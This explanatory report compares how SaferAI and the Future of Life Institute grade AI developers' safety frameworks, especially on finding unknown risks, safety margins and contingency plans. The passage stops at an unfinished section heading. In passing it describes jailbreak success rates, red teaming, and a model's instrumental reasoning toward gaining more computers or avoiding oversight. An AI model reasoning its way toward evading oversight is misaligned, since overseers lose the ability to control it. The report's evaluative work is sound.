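# How External Ratings of AI Developers Score Preparation for Unknown Risks and Safeguard Failure

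## The main ratings and what they grade

Several organisations outside the AI industry grade the developers of the most capable AI models on how well they prepare for severe harm. The two main ratings come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. SaferAI gives percentage scores to developers' published safety policies. FLI gives letter grades for a wider range of conduct, from safety testing to the treatment of whistleblowers. Together, the ratings provide a good deal of evidence on whether a developer looks for risks nobody has listed, leaves room for error and has a plan for when its safeguards fail. Most of that evidence is in the details behind the overall grades.

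### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a US nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements that recur include a timetable for testing, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates. The frameworks also differ. NVIDIA's and Cohere's, for instance, emphasise risks specific to a field of use and are not limited to catastrophic risks.

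Many of these documents stem from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where developers promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment for SaferAI, found that twelve developers had published one and six, including Mistral, had not.

Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some harms could be irreversible and dangerous capabilities may arrive before adequate safeguards exist. This is a reason to grade a developer's safety policies, or frameworks, before anything goes wrong. Lawmakers have also begun to rely on these frameworks. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply one to the EU AI Office, and California's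 SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it.

However, a developer that has promised little has few commitments to violate, and an outside review can show how much it has promised. SaferAI's researchers expect grades to work partly through reputation and partly by example, since a commitment made by one developer is evidence against a rival's claim that it is impractical. In the TIME article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said the ratings "fill a hole" for as long as governments make no assessments of their own. Other outside bodies look at practice more directly. AI Lab Watch scores developers' wider safety work, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes what it takes for an attacker to break a model's safeguards.

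### The basic terms in one example

SaferAI takes much of its vocabulary from older high-risk industries. To see how the terms fit together, suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help criminals break into company networks.

The developer first has to set its tolerance for this risk, meaning the greatest risk it says it will accept, ideally expressed as a severity and a probability. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage, and the developer here adopts that figure. A developer that states no tolerance still accepts some risk, but outsiders have to guess how much from the safeguards it chooses, and they will find it hard to notice if it later accepts more.

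Nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of a $500 million attack, so the developer needs a substitute that it can measure before release. It has the model attempt 100 simulated break-ins and counts how many the model completes without human help. The count is a key risk indicator (KRI), a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, with a threshold that triggers action. If the threshold is 20, a model that completes 25 break-ins triggers that action.

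Now the developer has to show that its safeguards, the measures that limit risk, are good enough. In this example, they are filters that block requests for attack code, monitoring of accounts for suspicious use, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Protections against misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, also count as safeguards. To judge the filters, the developer measures how often testers get past them with jailbreaks, prompts that trick the model into helping. This success rate is a key control indicator (KCI), a measure of how well safeguards work. Safeguards must reach a set KCI level once the model crosses a risk threshold, and here the developer requires a success rate below 1%.

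Together, the two indicators set a rule that if the model completes 20 break-ins, jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time. A careful developer also explains why meeting this rule keeps the remaining risk under its tolerance. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the thresholds of 20 and 1% are strict or lax.

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the measured level of risk or protection and the level at which harm becomes unacceptable. If the developer's analysis suggests that the danger becomes unacceptable at 40 break-ins, a threshold of 20 leaves a margin, while 39 leaves almost none. The margin matters because a test can understate the danger. Testers may miss some of what the model can do, and attackers may build better tools around it months after release.

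A contingency plan sets out in advance what the developer will do if the jailbreak rate never falls below 5%, such as pausing, restricting access or withdrawing the model. All of this covers cyberattacks only because the framework lists them. An unknown risk is a kind of harm, or a new route to a known harm, that the framework does not yet list, so the developer has no threshold for it.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

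Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, the paper gives reasoning, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers known risks, unknown risks and modelling how a risk turns into harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers risk tolerances, key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs). Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring whether they keep working. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the developer discloses.

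A framework receives one of seven scores on each criterion. It gets 0% if it contains nothing on the topic, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with sparse detail, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% if only minor gaps remain, 90% for excellent work and 100% for exemplary work. The researchers put the scores closer together at the ends of the scale to distinguish frameworks that omit a topic from those that mention it in passing.

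The total is the mean of four dimension scores, each a weighted average of its criteria. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is the mean of 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance. The criteria on unknown risks make up a fifth of the risk identification score and therefore 5% of the total, so a developer with nothing on the subject loses at most five points.

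SaferAI deliberately set its criteria at the high standard the researchers would expect of an industry like aviation or nuclear power, and no developer reached 50% in any dimension. To show what is feasible today, the paper also reports a peer ceiling, the total a developer would get if it matched the best score earned on each criterion. The peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median total of 18%. By dimension, it ranges from 75% in risk governance to 39% in risk analysis and evaluation. One explanation the researchers offer is that developers can adopt risk committees and audits from banking, while mature methods for setting and measuring an AI risk tolerance may not exist yet. If so, developers have less excuse for a low score in governance than in analysis.

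The peer ceiling is a composite that no developer has put into practice. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a developer outside the five that the researchers count as the frontier. Such a developer may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also helped one of the stronger performers, the Emirati company G42, write its framework, as the paper discloses.

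### How FLI grades a developer

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). The indicators cover watermarks on AI output, user privacy and military contracts as well as tests for dangerous capabilities, so the overall grade reflects many things unrelated to whether a developer has planned for safeguard failure.

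The Safety Frameworks domain is the closest to SaferAI's work because FLI took the domain's four indicators from SaferAI's dimensions and SaferAI supplied underlying evidence. FLI's own reviewers still do the grading. Agreement between the two ratings on this domain is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two entirely separate investigations. The Existential Safety domain concerns AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. It covers a developer's published strategy for controlling them, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers.

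Seven reviewers, a mix of machine learning professors and governance specialists, read the evidence and give each developer a letter grade for each domain within their expertise. FLI doesn't set weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decides what matters most. FLI then converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale (A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, down to 0 for F). It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers gave a developer B, C and C for a domain, its score for that domain would be 2.33, a C+.

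FLI does not publish grades for individual indicators, and it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Readers can see that Anthropic received a B- for Safety Frameworks in July 2026, but not what grade the company would have received for risk identification alone. SaferAI's scores are much more useful for questions about a single indicator.

Existential Safety is the weakest domain. In the July 2026 scorecard the best grade is D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of the nine developers have an F. (The summary text of the same edition puts the highest grade at C-, which does not match the scorecard.)

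### Editions and headline results

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first Index in December 2024. The table gives the most useful results for comparing the large developers. FLI's December 2025 figures come from its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Rating and edition | Scale | Headline results |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | 0 to 5 | Anthropic 2.2, xAI 0 |
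| SaferAI, July 2025 | 0 to 100% | Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 18% |
| SaferAI, paper by Stelling and colleagues, first posted December 2025 | 0 to 100% | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16%; median 18%, peer ceiling 54% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | F to A+ (0 to 4.3) | Anthropic 2.67 (C+), OpenAI 2.31 (C+), Google DeepMind 2.08 (C), xAI 1.17 (D), Meta 1.10 (D) |
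| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | F to A+ (0 to 4.3) | Anthropic 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), Meta 1.32 (D+), xAI 0.65 (F) |

SaferAI's October 2024 scores cannot be converted into its later ones, because SaferAI has since changed its scale and narrowed its evidence from all public documents to frameworks alone. Converting Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 to 44% therefore does not show that the company has since slipped by ten points. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of the first system, reserved the label "strong" for grades above 4, and every developer's October 2024 score fell far short of that.

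Which version of a framework was graded matters as much as when it was graded. The paper's totals cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 of May 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 and xAI's framework of August 2025. According to its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used the same three versions in late 2025, along with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 of April 2025 and Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1 of July 2025. Anthropic released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, so its 34% from SaferAI applies to a version it has since replaced. FLI's July 2026 grades cover evidence up to 3 June 2026, including Anthropic's new version.

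SaferAI has also updated its ratings since the paper, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The current totals are on SaferAI's website. FLI released the fourth edition of its own ratings in July 2026 and aims for two editions a year, so a winter edition may follow soon.

Small changes in FLI's letter grades deserve little attention. The published scores appear to be rounded down to the next letter, with C+ starting at 2.3 and B- at 2.7. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03 points, and Anthropic's C+ is 0.04 points short of a B-. Over the same period, FLI added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel. Either change could shift a score by that much even if a developer's conduct stayed the same. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to attribute to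 these changes.

Only five developers appear in both ratings: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI also rates Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA, all of which have published frameworks. FLI also rates Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, and urges them to publish full frameworks. The five shared developers rank differently in the two ratings. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's paper but clearly lower in FLI's Index, largely because SaferAI scores only written commitments.

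## Check what evidence each rating accepts

In 2022, Anthropic published research that included open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for risks nobody has specified. In a paper first posted in December 2025, SaferAI still scored Anthropic 0% on finding unknown risks, because the version of Anthropic's safety framework it graded contains no commitment to look for them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepts published research as evidence, so its reviewers could count the same work in Anthropic's favour. Readers comparing scores need to know what each organisation's scorers read and how they turn it into a grade.

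### Why SaferAI reads only safety frameworks

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on all of each developer's public documents. Its researchers assessed how developers red-teamed their models, modelled threats and limited risk, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. The researchers did no red teaming themselves. xAI's score of zero reflected how little it had published about risk management.

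Since 2025, the scorers have read only safety frameworks, for three reasons. A framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper or a model card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) may describe something the developer did once. Some developers also publish much more than others, so counting everything could favour the largest developers. Model cards vary in depth, even between models from the same developer, which makes them hard to score consistently.

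SaferAI gives Anthropic's 2022 research as an example of the first reason. SaferAI's researchers cannot tell whether Anthropic still works this way or ran an experiment that it later dropped. This concern is sensible for a reader who wants to know how Anthropic will treat its next model. However, a developer that has done open-ended red teaming once probably finds it easier to do again than one that has never tried, and a score of 0% does not reflect that difference.

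SaferAI also has to choose between policies when a developer has more than one. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI scored only version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it considered more comprehensive. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed reviewers both policies for its July 2026 edition. Under the compliance framework, more than 50 deaths from a single incident, or $1 billion in financial damage, counts as large-scale harm. FLI's reviewers could consider these thresholds when they judged Anthropic's risk tolerance, but SaferAI's scorers left them out. Including them might not have raised SaferAI's score much, because they specify a severity without a probability.

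### How SaferAI turns text into a percentage

Each of SaferAI's 65 criteria has a checklist. One covers how often a developer repeats its tests for dangerous capabilities. For a high score, the developer's framework should set a schedule based on both time (every six months, for example) and growth in the computing power used for training. It should also justify the schedule and commit to drawing out as much of the model's ability as possible in each round of tests. The December 2025 scores on this criterion cover nearly the whole scale.

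| Score | Meaning | Developers with this score on test frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Absent | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere |
| 10% | Bare mention | Google DeepMind |
| 25% | Sparse detail | None |
| 50% | Important gaps | G42, Magic |
| 75% | Minor gaps | Microsoft |
| 90% | Excellent | Naver |
| 100% | Exemplary | Anthropic |

OpenAI scores 0% here despite having the second-highest total of the twelve developers, while Naver scores 90% with the second-lowest total. SaferAI's scorers found no commitment in OpenAI's framework to repeat its tests often, though OpenAI may well do so anyway.

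The researchers admit that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp. Choosing 50% over 25% doubles the score on a criterion but hardly affects the developer's total. On test frequency, for instance, it adds about a third of a percentage point to the total. Readers who rely on a single criterion should therefore read SaferAI's written reasoning as well as the score.

A developer also scores higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider". SaferAI argues that a framework should settle what the developer will do before a risk appears, so that staff, regulators and the public can check it. A developer that says only that it "may" pause can carry on without breaking its commitment. On outside audits, for example, G42 (90%) and Anthropic (75%) score highest because they firmly commit to having third parties review their compliance. Some other developers promise audits only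 "as deemed appropriate", or limit them to security.

On some criteria, a commitment to outside checks can make up for missing detail. SaferAI normally bases 60% of the score for deployment safeguards, such as filters and usage monitoring, on how precisely the framework defines them, and 40% on evidence that they are good enough. If the framework scores higher for outside verification, that score replaces the other two. A developer could keep the details of its filters secret and still score well by committing to let independent experts test them. The same rule applies to security for model weights.

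The exception made no difference in the December 2025 scores for these safeguards. No developer scored above 25% for either kind of outside verification, and that score was never higher than the one it could have replaced. The commitment to outside checks also has to be in the framework, so an outside test that a developer reports only in a model card earns no credit.

SaferAI reviews the scores internally. One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between developers. The team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained, and rescored the relevant criteria when a developer updated its framework during the assessment. This should make the scores consistent, but all the reviewers co-wrote the paper and might share blind spots.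 Outsiders can check their work using the published reasoning, which is more than 100,000 words long.

### What a SaferAI score cannot show

SaferAI rates what a developer's framework says without checking whether the developer follows it. Its ratings will be too low for a developer with strong internal practices and a thin framework, and too high for one that writes good commitments and ignores them. SaferAI's researchers say that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also acknowledge that public ratings could encourage developers to make commitments mainly for their reputation.

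xAI shows how the second problem can arise. The company committed to sharing the results of its model tests, yet released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. SaferAI's researchers discuss this lapse in their paper, but it does not lower xAI's 25% for sharing results, because that score covers only the text of the framework. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in a draft of the framework. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

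The criteria also test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A developer can score well for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. In the earlier example of simulated break-ins, a threshold of 39 could score as well as one of 20 on the criterion for key risk indicators (KRIs), although a threshold of 39 leaves almost no safety margin. A developer can also score well for hiring outside auditors even if they lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

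SaferAI defends its criteria by arguing that they cover things developers ought to document publicly. It takes a low score to mean that the framework, as written, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a reasonable conclusion about the document, but a low score is weaker evidence about what the developer does, and a high score is even weaker evidence about that.

### What FLI's reviewers see

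FLI uses a much wider range of evidence. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected model cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, testimony to governments, news reports and results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They preferred the developers' own documents, and used investigative journalism to learn about practices the developers had not disclosed. The staff arranged the evidence by indicator and developer in grading sheets, which FLI publishes with the grades.

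FLI also emailed developers a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing, and others cover outside testing, internal use of new models, and general safety practices, including emergency response. Through the survey, a developer can earn credit for something it has never published, which SaferAI's rules don't allow.

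Not answering the survey can lower a developer's score in two ways. Reviewers have less evidence of good practice, and taking part is one of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that xAI was one of five developers, out of eight, that answered the survey for the previous edition, in December 2025. Its later failure to answer may therefore explain part of the fall in its overall score by July 2026, but FLI does not publish enough detail to show how much.

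Openness can also hurt a developer. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside testing relates to its internal use of new models. It said that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company. Reviewers could hold this against OpenAI, but they had no comparable fact about the developers that disclosed nothing. FLI acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a developer is careless or merely secretive.

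The Future of Life Institute (FLI) looks more closely at outside tests than SaferAI does. In its 2026 survey, FLI asks whether an outside tester has financial or governance ties to the developer, or depends on it commercially. FLI reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer payment to outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. SaferAI can credit a framework that commits the developer to choosing independent testers, but it does not examine the tests that later take place.

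Even so, FLI cannot verify most of what developers claim. It has to assume that their official reports are truthful, and calls this "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". It cannot assess some practices at all. For example, developers rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights from theft, so FLI looks instead at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models. FLI also warns that its benchmark results and documented incidents probably understate the real harm.

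### How FLI's reviewers reach a grade

The reviewers received the grading sheets on 3 June 2026. Their letter grades follow absolute standards, so the best developer in a domain can still get a poor grade. In Current Harms, for instance, an A requires "no meaningful safety failures", and a D means frequent failures and weak safeguards.

FLI sets no weights within a domain, so two reviewers can agree on every fact and still give different grades. Suppose a developer has strong oversight but no process for finding unknown risks. One reviewer gives the most weight to oversight and grades the developer B- for Safety Frameworks, while another gives the most weight to unknown risks and grades it D. The two grades average 1.85, which FLI would publish as a C-. Because individual grades are confidential, readers cannot tell this split from a case where both reviewers found the developer mediocre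 throughout.

FLI publishes some of the reviewers' comments, without names. These can explain a grade, but they don't show how much each point counted. Readers may dispute SaferAI's fixed weights, but they can use them to trace how each criterion affects the total.

The grading sheets also quote relevant law. For example, reviewers see the EU Code of Practice's call for open-ended testing next to the evidence on risk identification. FLI provides these texts, along with state laws from California, New York and Illinois, as context and not as grading standards. A legal requirement also doesn't show that a developer has complied with it.

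FLI summarizes Chinese rules for a similar reason. Chinese developers may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government relies more on regulation and official standards. FLI seems to have treated some of this context as evidence, since it remarks that the rating of each of the three Chinese developers "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". None of the three has published a framework, so SaferAI would have nothing to score, yet FLI gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for Safety Frameworks in July 2026. FLI attributes those grades partly to the commitments the two companies had signed and partly to their dedicated safety teams.

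### How independent the ratings are

FLI is a campaigning organisation as well as a rater. It has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. One of its indicators is whether a developer has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, a call to prohibit developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. FLI lists the statement among its own projects, so a developer can earn credit for supporting an FLI campaign.

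This is a good reason to be careful with the Information Sharing grade and, to a lesser extent, the overall grade. It matters much less for Safety Frameworks, which has no indicator of this kind. FLI chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and left the grading to them. It concedes that their backgrounds still shape their judgements, and some of them apply very strict standards. Cumming reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wants developers to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million. A developer could get a low grade from a reviewer with that standard and still be well ahead of its rivals.

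The two ratings are also connected, because FLI's Safety Frameworks domain relies on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. If SaferAI's indicators leave out an important practice, FLI's reviewers may overlook it too, and a mistake in SaferAI's evidence could end up in both ratings. FLI's Existential Safety domain likewise uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research.

However, FLI's reviewers can reach different conclusions from SaferAI's even when they use the same indicators and evidence. Both organisations have an item on identifying unknown risks. For this item, FLI's sheet includes a passage from OpenAI's safety framework about using red teaming and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) to find unknown vulnerabilities in its systems. SaferAI's scorers read the same framework and gave OpenAI 0%, because they wanted a process for discovering new kinds of risk from the model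 itself, and a search for security flaws does not qualify. An FLI reviewer could reasonably give OpenAI some credit for the same passage.

Another connection is financial. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that SaferAI's main funders in October 2024 were the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also co-founded FLI and was an early investor in Anthropic, which both ratings put first. None of this shows that he influenced a score. Readers can check SaferAI's reasoning on Anthropic against Anthropic's framework, but they cannot do the same for FLI's grades, which are confidential.

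Of the developers it rates, SaferAI has the closest tie to G42, whose framework it helped write. G42 came third in the December 2025 paper, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. This help could have raised G42's score even if every scorer was fair, because SaferAI knew which commitments its own criteria reward. G42's third place depends on its risk governance score of 38%, second only to Anthropic's. It scored 90% for having a risk committee of managers that meets regularly, and no other developer scored above 25% on this criterion. A framework can earn that score by describing such a committee, whether or not the committee does its job well.

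For these reasons, G42's third place is weak evidence that it manages risk better than Meta or Google DeepMind. FLI does not rate G42, so we can't check the ranking against FLI's grades. The other eleven developers' scores do not depend on G42's. G42 alone has the best score on three criteria, but removing it would lower the peer ceiling only from 54% to about 52%. SaferAI also scored G42 low on some criteria, giving it 0% for board oversight and 10% for its own search for unknown risks.

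### Evidence types compared

The table shows how each organisation treats five kinds of evidence, based on SaferAI's December 2025 paper and FLI's July 2026 edition.

| Evidence about a developer | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute (FLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment in a safety framework | Counts, with more credit for "will" than for "may" | Counts, mainly under Safety Frameworks |
| Model card | Does not count | Counts, mainly under Risk Assessment |
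| Survey answer | Does not count | Counts without verification; taking part is also an indicator |
| Outside test of a model or its safeguards | Only a commitment to such tests in the framework counts | Counts, including the tester's ties to the developer |
| Incident record | Does not count, even if the developer broke a commitment | Counts, mainly under Current Harms |

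## Judge the scores for finding unknown risks

Almost every developer scores close to zero on SaferAI's criteria for finding unknown risks. In the December 2025 paper by Stelling and colleagues, nine of the twelve developers got 0% for looking for such risks before release. Eleven got 0% for using what their testers find to update their analysis of how harm could happen. The only respectable score was Meta's 63% for looking for unknown risks after release. Because the scores vary so little, they are a poor guide to which developer is best at finding unknown risks. They are more useful for spotting what a framework leaves out, and the scorers' written reasons are even more useful for that.

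### How an open-ended search works

Ordinary red teaming starts from a list of known dangers. The developer in the earlier example has its model attempt 100 simulated break-ins because its framework already lists cyberattacks. In open-ended red teaming, the developer gives experts the model and enough time, but no list. They might find two kinds of unknown risk. The first is a new route to a known harm. For example, the model might imitate a company's staff on the phone well enough to talk the IT desk into resetting a password, which the 100 simulated break-ins will miss if they only involve attacking software. The second is a kind of harm that the framework does not list at all, such as quietly manipulating the share price of a small company.

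SaferAI also counts changes in a model that make a listed risk worse. Its example is a model that turns out to handle much longer prompts than its predecessors. Such a model might manage tasks it has seen no examples of, so the developer's old estimate of the risk no longer holds.

Methods for this kind of search already exist. Stelling and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming research and to a 2023 review by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries. They add that an earlier paper led by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, treats OpenAI's report on GPT-4o as a foundation for exploring hazards in a structured way. Developers' frameworks generally do not commit them to using these methods.

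A developer can also look for unknown risks through analysis, and SaferAI suggests three techniques in its checklist for risk modelling. In a fault tree, analysts start with a harm and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. In an event tree, they start with one event, such as the theft of model weights, and follow its possible consequences. A fishbone diagram sorts the possible causes of a harm into groups. These techniques are good at exposing overlooked routes to a harm somebody has already thought of. They are less likely to reveal an ability nobody knew the model had, because testers need to use the model to find one.

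### Searching before release

Two of SaferAI's criteria cover the search for unknown risks before a model is released, 1.2.1 for the developer's own search and 1.2.2 for a search by outsiders. Their checklists are nearly identical. The developer has to commit in its framework to a process for identifying unknown risks before release. It has to state the time, resources and model access that testers get, and explain why these are adequate. It has to state what expertise the testers need and explain why its chosen team has it.

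As an example with invented figures, a developer would probably earn full marks on 1.2.1 by committing to have ten specialists test each frontier model for six weeks before release. The specialists would come from fields such as biology, finance and computer security. They would have no list of risks to check, and they would also test a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The developer would explain that it chose six weeks because testers in earlier rounds found almost nothing new after the fifth week, and it would publish the qualifications that each specialist must have. For full marks on 1.2.2, it would make a similar commitment for an outside team.

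No developer came close to this in December 2025, when the best score on either criterion was 10%. The internal search counts for 70% of the combined score and the outside search for 30%. Amazon got 10% on both, for a combined score of 10%. G42 and NVIDIA got 10% for the internal search and 0% for the outside one, for a combined score of 7%. The other nine developers got 0% on both.

Amazon earned its 10% with a short passage about its network of red teamers, whom it calls "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". The scorers took this to mean that Amazon knows experts can discover new things by working with a model, but they found no commitment to look for new risks. The passage earned credit on both criteria because the network includes internal and external testers. Amazon's three-point lead over NVIDIA is therefore not evidence that it searches harder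 for new risks.

NVIDIA arguably gives unknown risks more thought. It acknowledges in its framework that standardised tests can miss failures that emerge only in particular situations, and it relies on human red teamers to catch them. It also promises to stress-test its models for "speculative risks that may or may not be present". However, the red teamers try to make the model produce harmful, biased or disallowed output, categories that NVIDIA chose in advance. SaferAI's scorers treated this as a search for weaknesses in known areas.

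NVIDIA also supports Garak, a public tool that scans models for vulnerabilities. Volunteers contribute new techniques to the tool, but NVIDIA earned no credit for an outside search because they mostly add more examples of known types of attack, such as jailbreaks. SaferAI wants qualified experts to look for kinds of risk that nobody has considered.

OpenAI also provides for red teaming by human experts, but only to confirm whether a model has crossed one of its existing capability thresholds. An unknown risk has no threshold, so nothing in this procedure would prompt the experts to look for it. OpenAI's score of 0% seems fair given the wording of its framework.

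Meta's 0% is easier to dispute. The scorers found no procedure in Meta's framework for identifying new risks before release, and recorded no relevant quotation. Yet elsewhere in the paper, under risk modelling, they quote a promise that fits the description. If Meta expects a model to "significantly exceed current frontier capabilities", it will hold a threat modelling exercise in advance to help determine whether the model may pose novel risks. (Threat modelling is a structured attempt to work out how someone could use a model to cause harm.)

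The checklist requires only a process, and Meta describes one, although SaferAI could reply that the heading for these criteria mentions open-ended red teaming and Meta promises analysis instead of hands-on testing. Meta gives no details on time, access or expertise in this passage, so it would not deserve a high score, but 10% or even 25% would be easier to defend than 0%. A score of 25% for its internal search would raise Meta's total by less than one point.

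### Using what the testers find

Under criterion 1.3.2.2, a developer is scored on whether it incorporates new findings into its risk models, which describe step by step how a harm could occur. For full marks, the developer has to commit to further modelling whenever open-ended red teaming or any other test reveals a new risk or a new route to harm. If the finding affects several risk models, the developer should update all of them.

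SaferAI's example is evidence of instrumental reasoning, in which a model works out that steps such as gaining access to more computers or avoiding oversight would help it reach a goal. A model that reasons this way could be more dangerous in several areas. A developer that revised only its account of loss of control might go on underestimating the risk of cyberattacks.

This step also matters for thresholds, as the phone impersonation example shows. Once testers have found that route, the developer should add it to its account of how criminals get into company networks. It may then find that an AI model that completes only 15 of the 100 simulated break-ins is as dangerous as it had assumed a model completing 20 would be. If so, the old threshold is too high, and without the update the developer would have kept it.

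NVIDIA scored 10% on this criterion in December 2025, and every other developer scored 0%. NVIDIA received credit for stress tests meant to account for "both known and emergent hazards", although the scorers thought these covered only hazards NVIDIA had specified beforehand. Amazon scored 0% because, although it uses its red teamers' early insights to choose safeguards, it does not mention revising its risk models.

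### Searching after release

Some risks appear only once a model is in use, because customers try things that testers did not think of and outsiders build tools that extend what the model can do. SaferAI's criterion 3.2.4 covers this period and has two equally weighted parts. The first requires the developer to have a structured process for finding new kinds of risk, or new routes to known harms, and to explain why the process would find them. The second is the equivalent of criterion 1.3.2.2 for risks the developer discovers after release.

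A developer might earn full marks by having a named team review usage data, incident reports and outside research every three months. It would also have to explain why these sources are likely to reveal new risks, and promise to revise its risk models whenever they do.

The table gives the December 2025 scores for all three stages.

| Developer | Search before release (1.2) | Findings update risk models (1.3.2.2) | Search after release (3.2.4) |
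|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| G42 | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Meta's 63% combines 50% for its search process with 75% for what it does with the results. Its framework describes periodic threat modelling exercises, including workshops where internal and external experts try to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new ways they could occur. Meta promises to design new tests if they find any. It was also more explicit than any other developer in accepting that future additions to its list could lie in "entirely novel risk domains".

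The process got only 50% because Meta leaves most of the details unspecified. It does not say how often the "periodic" workshops take place, which experts should attend or why workshops are a good way to find new risks, and it says the exact format may vary.

The same workshops could arguably have earned credit for the search before release. Meta does not tie them to a particular stage of a model's life, and a workshop held in the month before a launch might well uncover something about the new model. Meta's scores of 0% and 63% therefore depend partly on where SaferAI's scorers counted the workshops, and the gap is not good evidence that Meta ignores unknown risks until a model is public.

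Cohere scored 50% for its search process because it commits to continuous monitoring to identify risks, though mainly security vulnerabilities. It scored 0% for using the results. xAI scored 10% for its search process because it observes how people use its released models, but apparently to detect the kinds of risk its framework already covers.

### Why Meta's trigger comes late

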